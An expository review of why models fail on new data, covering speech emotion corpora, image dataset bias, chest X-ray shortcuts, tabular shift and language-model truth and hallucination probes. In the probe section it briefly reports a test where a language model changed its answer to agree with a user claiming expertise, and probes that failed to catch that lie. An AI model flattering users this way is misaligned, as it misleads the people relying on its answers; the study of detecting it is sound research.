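For a pair of corpora with the average scores in the first row of the earlier table, 100 labels would raise the correlation from 0.05 to about 0.51, compared with 0.77 for a model trained on the target. Each doubling from 25 to 100 labels recovered about 15 points of the gap. Doubling again to 200 recovered only 5, although that figure excludes one of the six pairs, which had too few clips.

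According to the graph's legend, all six pairs behind these figures combine a music corpus with the environmental one, although the abstract presents them as moves between corpora of the same kind. The labels therefore recovered most of the large gap, between different kinds of audio. The study has no label curve for the small gap, between corpora of the same kind, which is closer to the company's situation because its training corpus and its calls both contain speech.

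The curve also doesn't include a model trained only on the labelled target clips. A music model with a correlation of 0.05 on environmental sound contributes very little, so training on 100 labelled clips alone might have worked almost as well.

### Aligning to the wrong corpus

Zhang and Yao also tried correlation alignment (CORAL), which needs no target labels and recovered 22% of the gap. As a control, they aligned the source to an unrelated third corpus instead of the target, and this still recovered 14%.

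The third corpus contains no information specific to the target, so most of CORAL's 22-point gain must come from something the transformation does regardless of which corpus it matches. It might, for example, reduce the model's dependence on a few strongly correlated features. Only the remaining 8 points are evidence that the target's recordings helped, while ten labels recovered 20 points. Without this control, comparing CORAL with no adaptation would have made all 22 points appear to come from the unlabelled target data.

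The split between 14 and 8 is approximate. If the target and third corpora were both music, they would have had much in common, and the control would have removed some of the benefit of learning general features of music. Other ways of aligning the corpora did worse. Normalising each corpus recovered 6%, and a subspace method lowered the score.

### Does the direction of an effect transfer?

To find out why models trained on one kind of sound failed on another, Zhang and Yao edited 80 clips in three ways, each at several strengths, and tracked how the predictions of a music model and an environmental-sound model changed. When they slowed the changes in a clip's timbre, each model predicted lower arousal for about 70% of clips. They conclude that the direction of an acoustic effect transfers but its scale doesn't, so a music model still predicts lower arousal for smoother environmental sound,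 though it hasn't learned what counts as loud in an environmental recording.

Only one edit supports this conclusion. A second edit, adding sudden sounds, moved only 50% and 59% of clips in the expected direction, and the third didn't change the acoustic feature it was meant to change. Even if the two models responded to an edit at random, they would agree on the direction half the time. No listeners rated the edited clips, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would agree with the models.

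A wrong overall scale also can't explain the low scores, because rescaling every prediction leaves their order unchanged. A correlation near zero means the models put the clips in the wrong order. That can happen if several features each have the wrong scale, so that loudness, for example, outweighs everything else, or if some features reverse direction. Zhang and Yao found such reversals among measures of absolute sound level.

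### Gaps that data closes and gaps that it doesn't

Zhang and Yao use these results to distinguish gaps that close as a developer collects target data from gaps that remain because the model's input lacks the necessary information. To close the second type, the developer needs a different kind of input. They put the gap between music corpora in the first group and the gap between music and environmental sound in the second.

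In their own label curve, 100 labels closed about two-thirds of the gap between music and environmental sound, which contradicts the second placement. They showed only that changing the pretrained representation didn't close the gap, and even that is uncertain. With a single environmental corpus, they couldn't tell whether the models had failed on environmental sound in general or only on Emo-Soundscapes. CLAP, the one representation that clearly did better, was contaminated, so its result isn't evidence for or against their claim.

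They also placed physiological responses to sound in the second group. Their best predictor of skin conductance reached 31% of the highest correlation the measurements allowed. But they had no label curve for these responses and acknowledge that more data might have helped.

Adding 39 features for key and harmony to the basic ones narrowed one gap, raising the correlation for predicting how happy a piece of music sounds from 0.47 to 0.61. The researchers had said in advance that their distinction between gaps that need more data and gaps that need better features would fail if either could close the same gap. They changed only the features here, so the result doesn't show that more data couldn't close this gap.

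Öhman and Koufakou give a clearer example of both kinds of gap in their study of emotion in text. They used 25, 50 or 100 labelled target texts to correct a transferred model's probabilities with

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

About 50 labels worked almost as well as the full set on the film subtitles in XED, but on the social media posts in BRIGHTER, the remaining error hardly changed as the number of labels grew. This correction, like the shift b alone, doesn't change the model's ranking of the texts when a is positive, so a developer would have to retrain the model to fix a wrong ranking.

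On GoEmotions, the Reddit dataset, random samples often contained no example of a given emotion. When the researchers made sure that each sample included texts with and without the emotion, 25 texts were nearly enough. The company would face a similar problem, since 25 random calls would include only two or three angry callers if a tenth of its customers are angry.

### Few-shot results on emotional speech

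Few-shot adaptation means training with a handful of labelled examples per class. In *M4SER*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested it with a model that combines speech with an automatic transcript. They trained the model on IEMOCAP or MELD, added labelled clips from the other corpus, and tested it on that corpus with four emotions. The table also gives the share of the gap recovered on IEMOCAP, where the same kind of model reached a UAR of 80.1% when trained on that corpus.

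| Labelled clips per emotion | Total | MELD to IEMOCAP, UAR (%) | Share of the gap recovered | IEMOCAP to MELD, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62.2 | – | 57.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 64.4 | 12% | 57.9 |
| 10 | 40 | 67.7 | 31% | 58.7 |
| 20 | 80 | 68.7 | 36% | 59.4 |
| 60 | 240 | 75.9 | 77% | 62.1 |

The first 20 labels added little, but 240 recovered about three-quarters of the gap on IEMOCAP. Even 240 labels didn't make up for a poor model. SAMS, an earlier system that He and colleagues also tested, had an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 33.9% on IEMOCAP without target training labels and 45.3% with 240.

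These counts understate how many labels were used, because He and colleagues set aside a labelled 30% of the target corpus for tuning and used whatever they didn't train on to choose between versions of the model. Even the result listed with no labelled training clips depended on those labels. The researchers also don't mention keeping speakers separate when they split the corpus, so some of the gain may come from testing on speakers the model had already heard.

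Valence may need far more labels than arousal. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* tested transfer between English and Mandarin. For arousal, two hours of labelled speech in the new language were enough to make adapting a model worthwhile. For valence, an adapted model needed 10 to 20 hours (7,200 to 14,400 clips at five seconds each) to match one trained on 100 hours of the new language.

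### Adapting a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. It needs no source data, which is useful to a company that bought its model from someone else. Many of these methods minimise entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. A prediction of 60% angry and 40% calm has an entropy of 0.67, while 90% and 10% gives 0.33. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed the following procedure:

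1. The program freezes the network except for a scale γ and a shift β for each channel in its normalisation layers. These make up less than 1% of the parameters.
2. When a batch of inputs arrives, each normalisation layer rescales its features using the batch's own mean and standard deviation, then multiplies them by γ and adds β.
3. The network makes its predictions, and the program calculates their entropy.
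4. The program adjusts every γ and β slightly to lower the entropy, and uses the new values for the next batch.

Tent relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones. That held for a network trained on photographed house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, where one pass of Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. When the datasets were swapped, the network started with an error of 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

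A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model gives three calls anger scores of −1, −1 and 1, and converts each score s into a probability p = σ(s). To keep things simple, let adaptation only add the same number β to every score. The total entropy then changes with β at the rate

−Σ s p(1 − p) = 0.197 + 0.197 − 0.197 = 0.197.

Lowering β reduces the entropy because two predictions become more confident and only one becomes less so. Once β falls below −1, the model labels all three callers calm. Further updates make these predictions more confident, even if the third caller was shouting.

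Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, observed the same pattern in a network that detects tumours in tissue images. About half of the images from each new hospital showed tumours. At one hospital, the network labelled 85% of images normal before adaptation and 100% afterwards. At another, the share labelled normal fell from 63% to 52%, close to the true share. Entropy minimisation thus corrected a mild bias but worsened a severe one. According to *ZeroSiam* (2025), weaker starting models are more likely to collapse in this way, and emotion models are often weak on a new corpus.

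Nielen and colleagues prevent the collapse by weighting each example by 1/(K × the share of predictions in its class), where K is the number of classes. In the example with three calls, each of the two calm predictions gets a weight of 0.75 and the angry one gets 1.5, so their effects on β cancel out. But if the model labels nine calls in ten calm, each call it labels angry counts nine times as much as a calm one, even when that label is wrong.

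The 11 methods that Dong and colleagues tested between IEMOCAP and RAVDESS included Tent. The researchers also tried the methods on new speakers from the same corpus and on a move from scripted to improvised speech within IEMOCAP. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Task | No adaptation | Tent | Best of 11 methods | Worst of 11 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New speakers, IEMOCAP | 67.1 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 66.6 |
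| New speakers, RAVDESS | 72.5 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 69.6 |
| Scripted to improvised speech | 51.3 | 50.8 | 51.5 | 46.1 |
| IEMOCAP to RAVDESS | 37.8 | 37.4 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| RAVDESS to IEMOCAP | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 48.9 |

Tent never improved on the unadapted model. LAME, a method that gives similar clips similar predictions, tied for best on improvised speech but was the worst in the transfer from IEMOCAP to RAVDESS. Its accuracy of 28.7% there suggests that it gave nearly every clip the same label. Anger, happiness and sadness each make up 28.6% of the RAVDESS clips with these four emotions, so a model that labelled every clip as any one of the three would score almost the same.

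Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *EMO-TTA* without changing the network's weights. Their method uses CLAP's representation of a phrase such as "This is a happy sound" as the initial average for each emotion. As clips arrive, it moves each average towards the clips that probably express that emotion, giving uncertain clips less influence. It also updates its estimates of how common each emotion is and how the features vary together. Average accuracy on six emotion corpora rose from 32.6% to 40.5%. However, CLAP was a weak starting point, and even after adaptation its accuracy on MELD was 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions.

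### How fine-tuning damages a pretrained model

A company that fine-tunes a whole pretrained network on the labels it has bought may get worse results on other data than if it had trained only the last layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods in ten tests on images. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on new images like the training images, averaging 85% compared with 83%, but less accurate on images from a different distribution, averaging 59% compared with 66%.

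Suppose the right arousal score for a call is loudness plus pitch, each measured relative to an average call. A pretrained network computes the feature

z = b₁ × loudness + b₂ × pitch,

with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the last layer predicts vz, with v starting at 0. All of the labelled calls happen to have average pitch, so the pitch term is zero. If the developer trains only v, it reaches 1, and the model is right about every call.

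If the developer trains all the parameters in very small steps, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 1, at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The labelled calls give b₂ no gradient, so it stays at 1. The model fits every labelled call perfectly, but it multiplies pitch by 0.79 instead of 1, so it will underestimate the arousal of callers whose voices rise.

Training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network avoids this problem. In the example, v is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left to distort b₁. In the image tests, this two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar kinds of images and 10 on unfamiliar ones. However, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could do better than training the last layer alone when the pretrained features were poor or the two distributions were very similar.

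Another fix is to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) says this gives a good balance between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data. A developer can also penalise the network for moving far from its original weights or features. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) notes that these penalties matter even more when there are few labels.

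Developers can also fine-tune only some of the layers. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that this can work better than fine-tuning the whole model, but that the best layers to tune depend on the kind of shift. For speech emotion, *Efficient Finetuning for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition in the Age of Transformers* (2025) found that training the last three layers of wav2vec 2.0 worked as well as training nearly all of it. Training one or two layers was enough for arousal but not for valence.

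Choosing between these options also requires labels. If the company holds back 50 of its labelled calls for testing and a model's true accuracy is 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The company could detect a large drop in accuracy with 50 calls, but not a gain of two or three points.

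## Do image, medical and tabular models fail for the same reasons?

Image researchers measured how much performance drops between datasets soon after speech researchers did. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on each of six datasets to find photographs containing a car, then tested them on all six. Average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with a car above images without one, averaged 53.4% on the dataset used for training and 27.5% on the others. The relative drop ranged from 7% after training on PASCAL VOC to 73% after training on Caltech-101.

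As with EMO-DB in speech, some of the test sets were easier than others. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 76.7% on Caltech-101. But training on a different dataset still lowered the score on ImageNet, where classifiers trained on the other five datasets averaged 13.1%.

Torralba and Efros suggested that datasets differ in the scenes they include, in how photographers frame objects and in how labellers name categories. Datasets also differ in their negative examples, the images that don't contain the object. Detectors trained on three of the datasets did about 20% worse when the negative test images came from all six datasets instead of one. A detector of angry callers could fail in the same way if its training corpus contains no laughter, because its training never required it to distinguish laughter from anger.

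### What gives an image dataset away?

Torralba and Efros also trained a classifier to name the dataset an image came from. With 12 datasets, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. With only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The car pictures differed between datasets; Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

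Larger datasets haven't made it harder to tell which dataset an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) used three huge collections of web images: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from the web archive Common Crawl). A network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, and guessing would give 33.3%. When Liu and He randomly divided one collection into three, the network did no better than guessing on new images, so the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections.

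Researchers disagree about what those differences are. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) points to image size. Networks usually receive every image at 224 × 224 pixels, but shrinking a large photograph leaves different traces from enlarging a small one. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures measuring 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and one network assigned 808 of them to DataComp. Shrinking every real image to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarging it again reduced that network's accuracy from 84.2% to 70.9%.

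The networks clearly use traces of resizing, but these experiments don't show how much of the accuracy depends on them. Shrinking an image also removes real detail, and 70.9% is still more than twice the chance level. In a similar test with 100 times as many training images, Liu and He reduced images to 64 × 64 pixels, and accuracy fell by only 6 points.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the images by content, without dataset labels, using features from DINOv2, the pretrained vision model that Englert and colleagues had used for street scenes. The groups matched the three collections for only 47% of images, and the researchers conclude that the collections differ little in content. But such grouping follows the largest differences between images, such as animals versus buildings, and can miss smaller differences between collections. A simple classifier trained on the same features with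 dataset labels identified the correct collection for 66.9% of images.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, give more direct evidence that content differs between image collections. They had a model describe each image in a sentence, then identified the collection from the sentence alone with 63.8% accuracy. A written description preserves hardly any trace of resizing. YFCC had many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp had many digital graphics. Passing the images through a network that compresses and reconstructs them, which should remove some of the resizing traces, lowered the accuracy of classifying the images themselves only from 82.0% to 77.4%. The classifiers probably use both content and traces of resizing.

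Judging by the probes of Polak and colleagues, speech corpora are at least as easy to tell apart. But a successful probe in either field does not prove that other models rely on the same cues.

### Shortcuts in medical images

*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes an image version of the test on silence, in which Model and Shamir cut a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each image in several older datasets. These pieces contained no information about the object, so an algorithm that could still classify them must have used something else, such as the lighting or the camera.

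Medical images offer many such cues because hospitals differ in their scanners, procedures and patients. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite a study in which a classifier identified the source dataset of brain scans with 71.5% accuracy. For chest X-rays, Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks for detecting pneumonia could recognise the hospital and often did worse at a new one. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied partly on features unrelated to the disease, such as text markers on the image. Treatment can also leave a cue. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network for detecting collapsed lungs that learned to recognise chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a network could miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

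Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for signs of shortcuts across five collections of chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 networks on four of the collections to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from the fifth. Networks that were more accurate on the source collections were generally more accurate on the fifth too (correlation 0.86). But on 55,000 of those test images (77%), they were generally less accurate (correlation −0.60).

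Both correlations can hold at once if the better networks gain a lot on a few images and lose a little on many. Suppose network A is 80% accurate on the source and network B is 90% accurate:

| Target images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 77% of the images | 78% | 76% |
| The other 23% | 50% | 80% |
| All images | 71.6% | 76.9% |

Network B is better overall, but a hospital whose patients resemble the larger group would do better with network A.

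With only two networks, A and B, a researcher could always produce this pattern by picking images that A gets right and B gets wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used some networks to choose the subset of images and measured the correlation on other networks. The correlation stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen subsets and was near zero on the images that networks most often got wrong, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result.

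The researchers attribute the negative correlation to shortcuts, which they didn't identify. The correlation appeared, for example, among patients with certain conditions of the lung lining, where more accurate networks did worse. Those conditions may have been labelled by different rules in the fifth collection, which could also contribute to the pattern. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show how many diagnoses a hospital would get wrong.

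### How to divide a loss between its causes

With labelled target data, researchers can estimate how much of a model's drop in performance comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in P(y | x). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this by comparing the datasets on the kinds of input that both contain.

Let R_S(x) and R_T(x) be a model's error rates on source and target examples with the input x, and let p_S and p_T be the input densities. They define a shared distribution M with density proportional to

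p_S(x) p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)),

which is high only where both datasets have many examples. The increase in error is then the sum of three parts:

inputs, source to shared: average of R_S over M − average of R_S over the source

change in P(y | x): average of R_T − R_S over M

inputs, shared to target: average of R_T over the target − average of R_T over M

Suppose a model predicts whether people have a job. In the source state, 80% of people are under 40, and the model misclassifies 10% of them and 30% of older people. In the target state, only 20% are under 40, and the error rates are 15% and 40%. The shared distribution contains equal numbers of both age groups. The model's overall error is 14% in the source state. Moving to the shared distribution with the source's error rates raises it to 20%, switching to the target's error rates raises it to 27.5%, and moving to the target's mix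 of ages raises it to 35%. Of the 21-point increase, 7.5 points come from the change in P(y | x) and the other 13.5 from the change in ages.

As in importance weighting, a domain classifier replaces the unknown densities. With equal numbers of source and target examples, each example gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the other dataset. Examples that clearly belong to one dataset therefore get little weight.

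The method needs target labels to measure R_T, so the telephone company can't use it to find out what has changed in its unlabelled calls. A few hundred labelled calls might be enough for a rough answer, even if they were too few to train a new model.

### Why tabular models fail in a new place

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to tables of census and traffic data. Their testbed, WhyShift, compares 22 learning methods, each with 200 settings. The table below gives one strong method's loss of accuracy and the share of that loss due to changes in P(y | x). The R² in the last column measures how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across all the methods and settings, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

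| Data | Source and target | Loss (points) | Share due to P(y given x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
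| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially by changing the mix of ages within California. In their detailed results, changes in P(y | x) accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the 169 source–target pairs that lost more than 8 points, though their introduction gives the share as 80%. These figures describe large losses, mostly from moving to a new place. In older tabular benchmarks that train on one demographic group and test on another, models lost little compared with the best model for the target.

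A change in P(y | x) is concept shift in the broad sense, but here its cause differs from that in emotion corpora. The income task asks whether a person earns more than $50,000, a question that means the same in California and Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tables lack columns that matter, such as measures of the local economy. A person in California and a person in Puerto Rico with the same age, education and occupation can then have different chances of earning more than $50,000. The model in the loudness example also lacked relevant information, because it received only a recording's volume.

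When a column is missing, the developer can add it or collect target labels where the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed most. For the move to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found large changes among college-educated people in business and education jobs. Extra measurements of the voice, however, would not reconcile two emotion corpora whose labels conflict because they count votes differently.

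Liu and colleagues expect P(y | x) to change less for images because people can label an image from its contents. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) similarly argues that good human labels are consistent across images. This is plausible for images of cats and cars, but it describes emotional speech poorly, because listeners often disagree about the same clip.

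*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the 2025 revision of WhyShift by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers eight datasets and 45 methods and again finds that changes in P(y | x) are the most common type of shift. Methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found for images. The type of model and its settings mattered more than whether the method was designed to be robust.

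### When a good source score is a good sign

Some evidence from images is more encouraging. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. Accuracy fell, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between source and target accuracy on several other image tasks, including classifying wildlife photographs and satellite images. The correlation held across network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

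These results concern how models rank against each other, not how much accuracy they lose on new data. If every model lost exactly 20 points, the correlation between scores on the two datasets would be perfect. A developer could then safely choose the model with the best source score, but that score would overstate the model's accuracy on the new data by 20 points.

Speech studies give mixed evidence on whether the models that do best within a corpus also do best across corpora. For the five encoders listed from the comparison by Osman and colleagues, the within-corpus and cross-corpus rankings have a correlation of 0.8, but five encoders are too few to be conclusive. In the *VowelPrompt* experiments, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest scores within a corpus and the lowest across corpora.

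The codec example shows when the ranking of two models changes between the source data and new data. On the company's training calls, a model that judges by the codec is right 90% of the time and one that judges by loudness 80%. Suppose the loudness model is also right 80% of the time on a new set of calls. If the codec model is right 85% of the time there, it is still the better model. The ranking reverses only if the codec model's accuracy drops below 80%.

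*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular benchmarks resemble the 85% case. Their shortcuts never become harmful enough to reverse the ranking, so the benchmarks can't show whether a method for removing shortcuts works. This could explain why ordinary training does so well on them. The same evidence fits a simpler explanation, that harmful reversals are uncommon in natural data. Discarding every benchmark on which source accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on new data would leave the cases where shortcuts do the most damage.

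Reversals do occur in real datasets, though. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues report them on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, and on four of five other datasets. Miller and colleagues had already found a weaker correlation on Camelyon17. In WhyShift, source accuracy predicted target accuracy best where the inputs had changed and less well where P(y | x) had changed. The size of the change in P(y | x) doesn't fully explain the difference, since R² was 0.51 for taxi trips and 0.04 for traffic accidents.

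Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of models. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on digits whose colour was weakly linked to the label, and deliberately mislabelled some of the images. Networks that did better on the source also did better on the target when few labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were. On satellite images with wrong labels, networks that did better on the source still did better on the target if training stopped before they had fitted those labels. Annotators often disagree about emotion labels, so speech models may be prone to the same reversal.

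### Have web-trained models solved the problem for images?

Web data gives image models far more kinds of picture to learn from than earlier models had, which is probably why CLIP's features worked so well on paintings, cartoons and sketches. But large web collections still differ enough to affect a model's performance. Liu and He pretrained networks on each of six large image datasets and measured how well they could match altered copies of the same image. On every dataset, the network pretrained on it had the lowest loss.

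The gap was smaller when the datasets came from similar sources. On DataComp images, the loss was 1.77 for the network trained on DataComp, 1.79 for one trained on LAION and 2.67 for one trained on YFCC. DataComp and LAION both come from Common Crawl, while YFCC comes from Flickr. A network trained on a mixture of all six datasets, with the total number of images held constant, had the lowest average loss, but on each dataset it did no better than the network trained on that dataset alone.

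Researchers disagree about whether web-trained models generalise to new kinds of image or have simply trained on similar ones. Salaudeen and colleagues took models trained on images and text and tested them, without further training, on the subsets where ordinary networks with higher source accuracy had tended to have lower target accuracy. The reversal disappeared, and on chest X-rays the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.94.

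The researchers warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. The models hadn't trained on the source X-rays for this task, so they had no chance to learn shortcuts specific to those hospitals, and the source and target data were both new to them. Alternatively, since many of these datasets are public, the models may have trained on both. Repeating the pretraining without the test images and close matches would help to distinguish these explanations, but few outsiders could afford to do that for a large model. A hospital can more easily test a model on its own unpublished scans.

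### How closely the causes match

| Cause | Evidence in speech | Evidence elsewhere | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can tell datasets apart | Probes identified depression corpora with over 97% accuracy | Liu and He: 84.7% for three web image collections | Strong, though it doesn't prove that models use the difference |
| Shortcuts from equipment or procedure | Models predicted Alzheimer's disease from silence | Chest tubes and hospital markings in X-rays | Strong for medical images, less certain for everyday photographs |
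| Different labelling rules | Corpora count listeners' votes differently | Torralba and Efros suggested it for images but didn't isolate its effect | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
| Inputs that omit something important | The loudness example, and valence judged without the words | WhyShift: most large losses came from P(y given x) | Strong in principle, but measured mainly in tabular data |
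| Source scores that pick the wrong model | Fine-tuning raised scores within a corpus and lowered them across corpora | Reversals on tissue slides and most of the chest X-rays, but stable rankings on ImageNetV2 | Partial |

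## Do classifiers built on language models fail in the same way?

Suppose the telephone company also runs a chatbot and wants software that warns customers when an answer is probably wrong. The chatbot uses a language model, and language models train on so much text that it's hard to tell which datasets are new to them. But the warning usually comes from a small classifier trained on one labelled dataset, such as answers to trivia questions. Questions about phone bills are then new to the classifier, even if the language model's training text included many of them.

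*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that broad pretraining has generally made models more robust to new data, but that classifiers that use a language model's internal representation still struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

### Probes for truth and hallucination

At each layer, a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A classifier trained on these activations, called a probe, can predict whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. Researchers call fluent but false answers hallucinations.

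Marks and Tegmark (2023) helped popularise the idea that a simple linear probe can separate true from false statements. Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained probes on many different question-answering datasets and found that a probe trained on one dataset failed on the others. Marks and Tegmark's probes also did worse on new data, so Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, cite the 2023 paper among the encouraging results in one passage and among the generally negative ones in another.

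Azizian and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of seven datasets. The probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. The activations for most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison. The main change between these datasets is in the inputs.

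In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) got much better transfer with carefully matched true and false statements. Their probes generalised well between facts, definitions, logical inferences, fictional worlds and ethical behaviour. But they did little better than chance (AUC about 0.55) on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie.

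The pretence test changes what the label means, so the same statement gets the opposite label. A probe that detected literal falsehood perfectly would have an AUC of 0 on this test. The probes scored 0.55, so they tracked neither literal truth nor what the user expected.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between the source probe and one trained on the target. This is less surprising given that their measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data, and the target's own probe is nearly always right. Computing the measure also requires target labels, so a developer can't use it to forecast transfer.

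### A shortcut inside one benchmark

Unequal label proportions can make a hallucination detector look better than it is, as they did with the pooled depression corpora. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines RAGTruth, a dataset with three tasks. One language model hallucinated in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

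On RAGTruth, a rule that labels every text generated from structured data a hallucination and every other text correct had an AUC of 0.71. Two versions of a leading detector scored 0.73 and 0.75, but the version that scored 0.73 overall scored only 0.40 to 0.64 within individual tasks. The structured data had a recognisable format, and a probe could identify the structured-data task from the activations without error. A simple linear probe for hallucinations scored 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole and 0.51 on a different dataset, SQuAD.

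Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such shortcuts from the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the word predicted the label by itself. They trained only on TriviaQA and compared this method with ordinary right-or-wrong labels:

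| Language model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Balanced | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Balanced | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Balanced | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

Balanced labels gave a higher AUC in five of the six transfers, but a lower one on TriviaQA for two of the models. The probes also used activations from different positions in the text, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

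Balancing does not rule out shortcuts, although Bhandari and colleagues say it does. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct, but only 30% of long ones. A probe could accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones, and be right 70% of the time without any information about truth. It would have to combine the answer's length with the word that follows, which the small neural networks in this experiment can do.

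The labels also change in PopQA. It asks about obscure, ambiguous names, and the models often asked for clarification, which the scoring counted as a wrong answer. The "wrong" label therefore covered more kinds of response than in TriviaQA, and more responses received it.

### Where probes transfer, and whether pooling helps

Some detectors lose little on new data. *TriLens* (2026) uses the uncertainty of the next-word predictions implied by each layer, instead of the raw activations. Across four datasets, its AUC averaged 0.907 on the dataset used for training and 0.848 on the others, so it kept 86% of its advantage over guessing. SAPLMA, an older probe on raw activations, fell from 0.778 to 0.678 and kept 64%. Uncertainty may mean much the same thing in every dataset, while raw activations also reflect each dataset's topic and format.

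Probes also transfer better between similar tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems. But a probe can transfer poorly even when both datasets include the same task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, which contains summaries, and tested them on HaluEval. AUCs were 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

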